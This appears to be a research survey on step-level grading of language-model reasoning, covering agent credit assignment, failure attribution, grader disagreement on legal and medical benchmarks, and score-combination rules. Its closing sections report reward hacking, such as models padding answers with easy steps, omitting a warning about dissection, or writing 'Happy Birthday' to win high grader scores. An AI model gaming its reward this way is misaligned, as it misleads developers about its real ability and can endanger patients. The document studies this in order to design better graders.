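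The methods give different results when a failed attempt contains a good step or a successful attempt contains a bad one. In this example, four attempts at the same task each reach step 3, and the PRM either fully approves or fully rejects the step. The third and fourth columns show the values after a GRPO-style comparison of the four attempts. Xu and colleagues' training method does not compare attempts this way, so the last column shows the reward itself.

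| Step 3 | Task | Outcome reward only | OpenClaw-RL | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Succeeds | +1 | +1.34 | 1 |
| Bad | Succeeds | +1 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Good | Fails | −1 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Bad | Fails | −1 | −1.34 | −1 |

OpenClaw-RL encourages a good step even when the task fails, which helps if a later mistake caused the failure. But the PRM may be wrong about the step, so Xu and colleagues use a formula that stops an agent from gaining by collecting high step scores in failed attempts. With either method, step rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward, unless they take a particular form.

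Wang, Chen and colleagues report that adding step rewards raised the score of an agent using software tools from 0.19 to 0.25, and that of an agent operating a computer through its screen from 0.31 to 0.33. The tool-using agent was tested on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam with only 30 problems, and the computer-operating agent was tested on tasks from its own training set. Neither result is strong evidence that step rewards help agents with unfamiliar practical tasks.

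Xu and colleagues provide broader evidence from seven sets of questions. Their smaller agent averaged 37.5% correct, compared with 32.7% for the best agent trained on outcomes alone. The larger one scored 40.0%, compared with 38.1%. On three of the sets, they also tried other ways of combining the rewards. Their formula averaged 49.1%, compared with 44.6% for adding all the step scores to the final reward and 38.4% for using the raw step scores.

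The choice of grader also mattered. When the team replaced its PRM with an untrained Qwen3-8B, the larger agent averaged 34.9%, below the agents trained on outcomes alone. Yet the trained PRM was barely more accurate on a test of step labels, at 61.3% compared with 59.0%. Much of its advantage may have come from reliably returning a usable score. Other models often broke the required format, which led to persistently low rewards.

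Developers often write programs that check the result at the end of a task, such as whether the right customer received the right amount. *ProCredit* (2026) also runs these checks after intermediate actions and uses the change in progress to assign credit. It achieved the highest completion rate at three model sizes on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps. But checks on a shop's records could miss the value of looking up the return period, because that step doesn't change the records.

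### Two ways to label the same check

Looking something up can also be a waste. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must remember an instruction and act on it later, such as releasing an order once it has passed inspection. The agent has to visit the supplier's website to find out whether the order has passed, and each visit takes time or costs money.

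Di and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to decide which checks to make, using two kinds of label. The "outcome" label marks a check as useful if its result improves the agent's current decision. The "due" label marks it as useful if the agent needs it to act on something due at that moment. The data, model and budget were the same for both.

The two labels worked about equally well. Across two tests and four budgets, scores with the outcome label ranged from 0.002 lower to 0.005 higher than with the other label, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest difference was in the number of checks. At the smallest budget on one test, the model trained on outcome labels averaged 30.6 checks and the other model averaged 36.3, though their scores were almost the same.

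This comparison is cleaner than most because only the labels differed. Labels based on whether a check helped worked about as well as labels based on whether it was needed. But both kinds of label grade a single action, and "outcome" here means the quality of one decision, so the experiment doesn't test whether grading final results works as well as grading steps.

A check can also look useful on its own but leave too little of the budget for later. To study this, Di and colleagues used hindsight to work out the best schedule of checks for each simulated week. They trained one model to imitate these schedules and another to imitate the best choice at each moment. With 10 checks a week, the first model scored 0.018 higher in one experiment and 0.014 higher in another. With 31 or 42 checks, the two models behaved identically. Judging each check by its immediate value was therefore good enough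 unless the budget was very tight.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When an AI agent fails at a task, its developer usually wants to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether models can find that step. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for example one that browses the web and another that reads files. For each failure, experts marked the agent responsible and its decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

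More than one mistake can meet this definition. In the refund example, the agent could have succeeded by choosing the right order in step 3, or by noticing the wrong number in step 4 before paying. Who&When uses the earliest such mistake, which here is step 3. This may differ from the first wrong step in AgentProcessBench, because an agent can make an earlier mistake that isn't decisive, such as formatting its first search badly and immediately repeating it correctly.

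Even experts found the labelling difficult. Three of them spent a total of 84 hours on the logs, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion. No one reran the tasks with the mistake corrected, so the labels rest on the experts' judgement of what would have happened.

In the original tests with GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the responsible agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading the log one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent decisive mistake was the best way to find the step where that mistake occurred, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero. The predictions were still useful when combined across logs. In the one system with enough logs to compare, all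 three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failures.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same dataset, which has short logs of about 9 steps and long ones averaging 29. The table gives the percentage each model got right. The random-choice scores come from Zhang, Yin and colleagues.

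| Grader | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the gap between the two Claude models on the last measure is a single log. On the long logs, Opus 5 usually identified the agent that had failed but found the faulty step only about a third of the time. A developer would still have to read through that agent's actions to find the mistake.

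Models may hold more information about the failure than their answers show. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to find the decisive step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the best prompting method found it in 14.3%. However, only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so some of its advantage could come from patterns in the labels, such as where in a log mistakes usually occur.

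Another approach is to trace how a mistake spreads. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. They separately look for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. A model then judges, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether correcting it would have saved the task. Their accuracy at finding the step responsible for the failure was 4.4 points above the previous best on short logs and 3.5 points above it on long ones.

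The method also needs rules for assigning blame. Suppose one agent had planned the refund and left out the return period, and a second had carried out the plan exactly. Correcting either agent's action could have prevented the mistake. Liao and colleagues use fixed principles to separate the agent that introduces an error from those that only carry it out, which here would put the blame on the planner. A shop that expects every agent to check its policies before paying out money might reasonably blame the second agent instead.

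## Why graders disagree about steps

When two graders mark the same reasoning differently, they may disagree about where a step begins, whether the response contains it, how good it is, or which standard it has to meet. A single agreement figure doesn't distinguish these disagreements. Lawyers agreed closely on LEGIT's issue rubrics (alpha 0.87) and physicians reached a kappa of 0.69 on MedPRMBench, but in both projects someone had already divided the reasoning and chosen the standard.

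### A four-step test at the European Court

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had graders judge separately whether each step was present and how good it was. They used cases from the European Court of Human Rights about Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. The Court works through four questions:

1. **Interference:** Did the state restrict the applicant's freedom of expression?
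2. **Lawfulness:** Did the restriction have a basis in national law?
3. **Legitimate aim:** Did it serve one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as national security or preventing disorder?
4. **Necessity:** Was it necessary in a democratic society? This includes whether there was a pressing social need and whether a milder measure would have been enough.

There is no violation without an interference. If there was an interference, the state loses when the answer to any of the other three questions is no.

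OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case, wrote an analysis and predicted the ruling under three different prompts. One gave no method, one set out the four steps as a legal expert had written them, and one used steps that the model had drawn from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared 30 pairs of analyses, covering 22 cases, with the Court's own reasoning. They marked whether each step was present and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. Three newer models graded the analyses in the same way.

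The students gave the highest ratings to analyses written with the expert's steps (4.45 on average), followed by those based on the guide (4.22) and those written without a method (3.95). But the predictions were right in 77% of cases with either set of steps and in 82% without a method, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 77% of cases.

Across all the rated analyses, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was only 0.08. The average comprehensiveness rating was 4.27 for analyses with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of legal reasoning. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because with 60 ratings a true correlation of about 0.3 could easily produce a figure this low, and most of the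 ratings were near the top of the scale. The paper also prints the expert prompt with its last rule reversed, so that the model should predict "violation" when the restriction was necessary. If GPT-5.4 received that version, some of its wrong predictions may have come from following the prompt.

### Where a step begins

When GPT-5.4 drew its own method from the Court's guide, it produced three steps instead of the expert's four, because it combined lawfulness and legitimate aim. An analysis that handles everything well except the aim would get three of four steps right under the expert's division. Under the model's, it would get two of three, or all three if the grader passes a half-finished step.

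To allow for this, the instructions told the model graders to count a step as present even if it shared a paragraph with another. But the boundaries between steps can still affect the quality score. One analysis identified the correct legal basis for a restriction but scored low on lawfulness, partly because it didn't separate that question from the question about the aim.

Graders have even more freedom when they choose which passages to mark. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023), two experts in human rights law highlighted the facts that supported their predictions in 40 European Court cases. They highlighted each case once per alleged violation, 76 times in all. Their word-by-word agreement averaged a kappa of 0.24, and the highest kappa was 0.56.

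One expert highlighted 485 words per allegation on average and the other 373, but this difference in length explains little of their disagreement, which came mostly from choosing different facts. If the shorter selection had always fallen inside the longer one, these averages would give a kappa of about 0.85.

A badly placed boundary can also leave a grader with nothing to judge. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used two automatic methods to pick out the passages behind a model's predictions. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". A legal expert found that in nine of ten cases for one method, and seven of ten for the other, the passages neither supported the outcome nor gave enough information to reach it.

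### Whether a step is present

The three law students in the European Court study agreed on whether a step was present for 229 of 240 steps, and any two of them agreed 97% of the time on average. Yet their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.14. This measure works like Cohen's kappa but averages over every pair in a group of graders.

The published figures fit only one pattern of votes. All three students found the step in 229 cases, two found it in nine, and only one found it in two. All three never agreed that a step was missing. The table compares this with two invented sets that have the same 11 split votes but more missing steps.

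| Set of 240 steps | All say present | All say missing | Split | Average agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court study | 229 | 0 | 11 | 96.94% | 96.45% | 0.14 |
| Three steps clearly missing | 226 | 3 | 11 | 96.94% | 94.08% | 0.48 |
| About half the steps missing | 115 | 114 | 11 | 96.94% | 50.01% | 0.94 |

In the real study, 707 of the 720 individual votes were "present", so two votes drawn at random would match 96.45% of the time. The students' agreement could exceed chance by at most 3.55 percentage points. It exceeded chance by 0.49 points, so the kappa was 0.49 ÷ 3.55, or 0.14. If three steps had been clearly missing, the kappa would have more than tripled, even with the students agreeing just as often.

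Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact of these lopsided ratings. That is largely right, but the kappa also reflects the fact that the students never all agreed that a step was missing, which the 97% doesn't show. The study therefore gives no evidence that graders can agree on a missing step, the main thing a check for presence has to detect. The model graders also reported more gaps than the students. In analyses written without a method, they found the lawfulness step about 82% of the time, compared with about 90% for the students.

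### How good a step is

The students' ratings for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was 0.09, again because most ratings were 4 or 5. Agreement among the three model graders was higher, with an alpha of 0.41. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but can't replace human graders.

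This may be too hard on the models, because the students' average is itself a shaky standard. There is a common formula for how reliability grows when several graders' scores are averaged:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one grader. If r is 0.09, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23. We would then expect even a perfect grader to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks better compared with 0.48 than with 1. We can't tell from the data whether the models or the students were the worse graders.

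The two groups also disagreed about which step was weakest. The students found the most serious problems in the analysis of necessity, while the models gave their lowest ratings to the legitimate aim with two of the three prompts. A developer using the grades to decide what the model should practise would choose different steps depending on who graded them.

Reviewers can differ by much more when the answers vary in quality. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to German law exam questions, which require a fixed form similar to IRAC. Reviewers scored ten aspects of each answer for a total of 100 points, with 50 needed to pass. Each of 45 answers received three independent reviews. The highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average, so one reviewer might fail an answer with 40 points and another might pass it with 64.

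The averaged scores still had a reliability of 0.84. Reliability compares the differences between reviewers with the differences between answers, which came from people working alone, people using AI, and AI models working alone. If the 0.84 refers to an average of three reviews, the formula above gives about 0.64 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for six. Using more reviewers can therefore rank answers dependably even when any one score is far off.

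Nagl and colleagues compare their result with an earlier German experiment by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, compared with 5.2 points on the same scale in *BenGER*. But a set of 23 grades tends to have a wider range than a set of three. If grades follow a normal distribution, these gaps correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in Hufeld's experiment and 3.1 in *BenGER*, so the *BenGER* reviewers disagreed considerably more.

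Some of this disagreement may come from differences in strictness. If one grader marks every answer two points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly although they never agree. For *LEXAM*, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts mark 50 answers from 0 to 10. The average correlation between experts was 0.70, but a weighted kappa, which also penalises differences in strictness, was 0.49. Two experts' marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. A developer can correct for a strict grader by adding points to their scores, but this doesn't help when graders rank the answers differently.

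### Which standard applies

Graders can agree on every fact about a response and still give it very different grades. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a mock Thai bar exam. Three examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. Each grader had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation.

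The examiners agreed well on two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75. On the remaining question, alpha was −0.34, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. Most of the disagreement was over three of the five answers to that question. Each had the right conclusion about a company's liability but left out the section of the law that protects outsiders who act in good faith, which is decisive in the model answer.

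The regulation gives 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. It doesn't specify which applies when a decisive citation is missing. The scores were as follows:

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
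| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three examiners accepted the first answer's conclusion. Examiner A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable, but B and C gave credit for an argument that covered good faith without naming the section.

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these three answers an average score in or near the range used by B and C. Three gave averages between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its scores on the other answers were too erratic to treat this as agreement with A. A developer who used a panel of models to look for disputed steps would have missed this dispute almost entirely.

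The sample is small, and the three contested answers all involve the same gap in the regulation, so they are closer to one decision by A repeated three times than to three separate pieces of evidence. Still, when Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed those answers, the examiners' alpha rose from 0.36 to 0.73, close to the 0.79 for the three models in the table. That gap accounted for almost all of the difference in agreement between the examiners and the models.

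When the reference is a court judgment, graders may also disagree about whether to compare a response with the court's conclusion or with the information the model had. In one of Raina and colleagues' cases, a Turkish prison withheld printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him. Using the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that this was unlawful, but didn't decide the point. The Court accepted that withholding them was lawful because the parties didn't dispute it, which the model couldn't have known. A grader who compares conclusions will mark the step wrong, while one who considers only the facts supplied could object to the missing decision but not to the mismatch with the Court.

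### Missing information

Sometimes graders apply different standards because nobody has told them exactly what to assess. The experts in the study of highlighted facts wanted to know whether an allegation was the main complaint or a secondary one. Their average kappa was 0.09 for allegations missing from the Court's database, which were usually secondary, and 0.28 for the rest. They also agreed less on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has several parts. The task didn't specify which part the applicant had relied on.

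Disagreement among judges poorly predicted disagreement between these experts, who agreed more on cases where the judges had split (0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that later rulings may have settled the questions that once divided the Court.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. In HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, physicians judge whether a model's response to a health question meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response checked against one criterion. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36. The original HealthBench paper reports agreement of 55% to 75%, apparently using a score that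 weights "met" and "not met" equally even though "met" is much more common.

For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each health question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is unclear | 28.0% |

Unsettled medical knowledge made almost no difference to the odds that physicians would disagree, perhaps because they can agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. Missing information more than doubled those odds. For example, someone might ask whether to take an anticoagulant for chest pain without mentioning any test results. One physician may assume that a doctor has already ruled out aortic dissection and pass a response that another would fail.

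Supplying the missing details would reduce disagreement only to a limited extent, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

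### When votes on steps and votes on the answer conflict

When graders disagree, a vote on each step can contradict a vote on the whole response. Suppose three doctors grade advice for the patient with chest pain. To pass, the advice must both support the diagnosis of a heart attack and address the possibility of dissection.

| Grader | Supports the diagnosis | Deals with dissection | Whole response |
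|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | Fail |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Most of the doctors accept each required element, so a system that counts votes by element passes the advice, even though two of the three doctors would fail it. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) describes this problem in courts with several judges. A majority of the judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority may find that the defendant broke it, even though most of the judges think the defendant should win.

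Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that changing the voting rule can't fully solve the problem. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of views from each person, give everyone equal weight, and settle every question the same way, using only the votes on that question. No such rule can always produce complete and consistent group verdicts on two elements and on whether both are met. A developer has to give up one of these conditions, for instance by having graders vote only on the elements and working out the final verdict from those votes, or by having them vote only on the whole response.

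When every element is required, voting on each element can only make grading more lenient than voting on the whole response. If most graders pass the whole response, they must also have passed every element, so it also passes the element votes. But a response can pass every element vote even if most graders would fail it as a whole, and the gap widens as the number of elements grows. Suppose each of three graders has an independent 70% chance of approving each element. With two elements, the response passes 61% of the time under element votes and 49% of the time under votes on the whole response. With four elements, the figures are 38% and 15%.

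Leniency can be useful if the disagreements are just slips. Suppose each grader is right about each of two elements 80% of the time. Voting on each element then passes 80% of responses that meet both elements, compared with 70% for voting on the whole response. It also passes 9% of responses that meet only one element, compared with 7%. The extra false passes may be acceptable for an exam but not for a decision about heparin, where a hospital might want someone to review the advice whenever a doctor objects.

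### Which disagreements to average out

Averaging works when graders make independent mistakes about something with a right answer. One grader overlooks a sentence and another misreads a date, and with enough graders these slips tend to cancel out. The best test for such slips is to have the same person grade the same step again later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time on cases with atypia, or abnormal-looking cells. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained 81.8% comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

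Repeated grading is less informative with models. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues had Claude 4.6 Opus grade the Thai answers three times, its scores were almost identical, but a different reading of the regulation could still be reasonable.

Averaging works poorly when graders hold different but defensible views. The Thai examiners gave the first contested answer 1, 7 and 8, which averages 5.3. Under the regulation, a correct answer with that score has "acceptable" reasoning, but none of the examiners thought that. Recording both readings would be more accurate. The Bar Council could also settle the question by adding a rule about missing citations.

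Developers can also lose the minority view when they choose a model grader. *LEXAM* tests a grader by leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether the model's score or that expert's is closer to the average of the other two. Its panel of models was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out. This test makes sense if the experts differ because of mistakes. But on the contested Thai answers, a model that shared Examiner A's reading would fail it because B and C outnumber A.

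Experts can reduce disagreement by working out the standard together before they grade. Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts label pilot cases independently, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. The experts went through four rounds and twelve cases, and had to define, among other things, when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Akarajaradwong and colleagues skipped this stage because it would have hidden the differences they wanted to study. A developer can reduce disagreement and still study it by collecting independent grades before the discussion and keeping them afterward.

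A grader can be consistent and still be wrong, so the developer also needs to know the reasons behind a grade. Suppose two doctors pass the advice to give heparin even though it never mentions dissection. One believes that heparin is harmless to someone with a torn aorta, a factual error that the developer should correct. The other knows the danger but thinks dissection is too rare to justify delaying treatment when nothing else points to it. Other doctors may disagree, but this is a judgement about acceptable risk, and averaging the grades would hide the choice that the hospital has to make.

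## Combining step grades and training on them

Best-of-N selection and most reinforcement learning methods need one score per response. For a response with step scores r₁ to rₙ, the four common rules for combining them are:

lowest = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

mean = (r₁ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

product = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

last = rₙ

Here is an invented trace in which a model works out a patient's first dose of heparin, with the scores a PRM might give.

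| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. The patient weighs 80 kg. | 0.9 |
| 2. The hospital's rule is 60 units per kilogram, up to a limit of 4,000 units. | 0.9 |
| 3. 80 × 60 = 4,200. | 0.1 |
| 4. That is over the limit, so the dose is 4,000 units. | 0.8 |

The lowest score is 0.1, the mean is 0.68, the product is 0.06 and the last score is 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.5, the trace passes under the mean and the last score and fails under the other two. Step 3 is wrong, since 80 × 60 is 4,800, but the wrong figure and the correct one are both over the limit, so the dose is still right. A nurse about to give the drug mainly needs to know that 4,000 units is correct, while a developer training the model should care about the multiplication, because the same mistake could harm a lighter patient.

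The rules can also rank responses differently. A second trace with four steps that each score 0.6 would rank above the first trace by lowest score or product, but below it by mean or last score.

The meaning of the last score depends on the labels the PRM learned from. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as wrong. A PRM trained that way should give step 4 a low score too, so its last score would reflect the whole trace. A PRM that judges each step on its own merits gives step 4 a high score, so its last score gives no information about the first three steps.

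If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole trace is right. However, PRM scores are often not accurate probabilities. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that the product matched the correctness of the answer fairly well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions to harder problems got low products. This may be partly because harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

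### Longer traces

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent. If every step has to pass, the chance that it accepts a sound trace of n steps is

0.95ⁿ

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, its errors are independent, and one rejected step fails the whole trace. A sound 10-step trace then has a 60% chance of passing, and a sound 30-step trace has a 21% chance. To accept 90% of sound 30-step traces, the grader could wrongly reject only about 0.35% of sound steps. Grading a trace by its lowest step score causes the same problem whenever there is a pass mark. Multiplying the step scores penalizes long traces even when the grader makes no mistakes, because thirty scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.21.

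The mean has the opposite weakness, because a false step lowers it less in a longer response. If one step scores 0.1 and the others score 0.9, the mean is 0.82 for a 10-step response and 0.87 for a 30-step one.

A strict rule, which passes a trace only if every step passes, can still be useful for comparing traces of the same length. If the grader passes 95% of sound steps and 25% of false ones, a sound trace is 3.8 times as likely to pass as one of the same length with a single false step (0.95 ÷ 0.25). Comparing traces of different lengths is riskier. A sound 10-step response is almost three times as likely to pass as an equally sound 30-step one, so best-of-N selection would favour short responses and training would push the model toward fewer steps.

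Real graders' mistakes are not independent. The PRM trained for MedPRMBench rejected about 5% of the correct steps in corrupted solutions, yet it flagged a step in only about 2% of the solutions that had no errors. Many of its false alarms were evidently in solutions that should have been rejected anyway. A developer should therefore measure how often a grader accepts error-free solutions, because an estimate based on the error rate per step can be much too low.

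### Independent reasons for one conclusion

The lowest-score rule gives an argument the score of its weakest step. This suits a legal claim whose elements must all be proved, such as the insurance case in LEGIT, which has three elements.

But the insurer had to defeat only one of those elements. If its lawyer argues against all three and the arguments score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the lowest-score rule gives 0.2 to a case that should win. Taking the highest score gives 0.9, which is much closer to how a court would decide.

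Some arguments need both rules. In the chest-pain case, suppose the ECG and the troponin result would each be enough to support a diagnosis of heart attack. The steps based on the ECG score 0.9 and 0.8, but the laboratory mixed up the blood samples, so the troponin step scores 0.1. A grader can take the lowest score within each line of reasoning and then the highest of those scores, which gives 0.8. This follows Pollock's view that a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. The method doesn't work when the reasons are convincing only together.

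The highest-score rule is also easy to exploit. If a model adds ten worthless arguments and the grader has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, at least one will get through about 40% of the time. The rule also doesn't penalize the false claim about troponin, which a doctor might rely on later. Reporting two grades would be safer, one for whether the conclusion has enough support and one for whether every statement is true. Someone also has to mark which reasons are independent, because a list of step scores doesn't contain that information.

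### Training on medical questions without the answers

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, used the lowest-score rule to train models on medical questions without giving them the answers. An existing method, test-time reinforcement learning, does this by majority vote. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every response that matches it earns a reward of 1. The method has worked well in mathematics.

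It did poorly on multiple-choice medical questions. The average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 0.635 to 0.671, and the accuracy of its most common answer barely changed. Its responses also became much less varied, so the model gave the same answer more often but was correct only slightly more often.

To test whether medicine was simply harder, the team trained a model on competition maths problems in two formats, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy rose steadily when the model had to write its own answer, but rose at first and then collapsed when it had to choose from four options.

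The number of possible answers affects what happens when the majority is wrong. In this invented example, the model answers a question eight times.

| Format | Right answer | The eight answers | Counted as correct | Responses given the right reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 42 | 17, 17, 17, 42, 42, 8, 30, 51 | 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Four options | C | B, B, B, B, B, C, C, A | B | 1 of 8 |

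When answers are free-form, different mistakes usually lead to different answers. Responses of 8, 30 and 51 don't match the majority, so they correctly earn nothing. With four options, different mistakes often end at the same letter, and if that letter is the majority answer, training reinforces all of them. Fan, Pu and colleagues measured how much scattered mistakes protect the rewards by subtracting the share of majority answers that were right from the share of responses that got the right reward. The difference was 0.246 for free answers and 0.001 for four options.

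The paper's own method, PROSE, ignores whether responses agree. Med-PRM scores each step from 0 to 1, and a response's reward is its lowest step score, or 0 if a program can't find an answer in the response. GRPO then updates the model as usual, and the trained model runs without the PRM. The results below are the Llama model's average accuracy over 16 responses per question.

| Questions | Before training | Majority-vote rewards | PROSE |
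|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 0.636 | 0.672 | 0.724 |
| MedQA, four options | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.756 |
| MedMCQA | 0.556 | 0.573 | 0.623 |
| DDXPlus | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.671 | 0.740 |

The team trained a separate copy of the model on each set, using the test questions without their answers, so some of the gain could be specific to those questions. When they trained a model only on the five-option MedQA questions and tested it on other sets, accuracy rose from 0.657 to 0.723 on DDXPlus but only from 0.550 to 0.561 on MedMCQA.

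The baseline learned from guessed answers, and the team did not train a version on the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that step grades can beat a majority vote, but does not show whether they beat ordinary outcome grading. PROSE needs no labels for the new questions, but it still depends on labelled reasoning, because Med-PRM was trained on it.

Training on the step grades usually worked better than using them to choose among responses. With the Llama model, picking the response that Med-PRM scored highest out of 16 gave an accuracy of 0.700, while taking the most common of 16 answers from the PROSE-trained model gave 0.749. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, selection did better, 0.633 to 0.614. The team suggests that training can't improve a very weak model's reasoning, whereas selection needs only one good response among the 16.

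The rule for combining the scores was essential. On the five-option MedQA questions, rewarding the lowest score raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Rewarding the mean drove the reward close to its maximum of 1, but accuracy eventually fell to 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. A model can inflate the mean by adding easy steps. For example, a response with steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a mean of 0.67. If the model adds seven steps that score 0.95, such as restating the patient's age and symptoms, the mean rises to 0.87 but the lowest score stays at 0.2.

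A model can raise its lowest step score by leaving out the weakest step, although Fan, Pu and colleagues argue that the score can improve only when that step improves. If "I can't tell whether this patient has a dissection" gets the lowest score, deleting it raises the reward and makes the response more dangerous. The fall in coverage after training on LEGIT may be a milder form of this problem.

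### How models exploit step rewards

The clearest examples of this kind of gaming come from mathematics, where researchers can compare step scores with the true answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first credited each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, the standard approach in reinforcement learning. Training collapsed after about 25 updates. The PRM gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

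The team then replaced the sum with the lowest score. Each step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. For scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the credits are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. This kept training stable for more than 200 updates, but by about update 270 the model was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. These replies contained no reasoning and so no false steps, and the PRM gave them high scores because it judged each step without information about whether more steps would follow.

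Gaming appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone. When the team also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy on five tests reached 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over the PRM alone came from one small test, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The stable training is therefore better evidence for adding answer rewards than the higher average is.

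Agrawal and colleagues found similar gaming when they rewarded the product of the step scores. On a set of hard maths problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The PRM gave the model an average score of 0.51, but a second PRM that had not been used in the training gave it 0.03. A developer in law or medicine could run the same check without an answer key, although it would miss the problem if both graders made the same mistakes.

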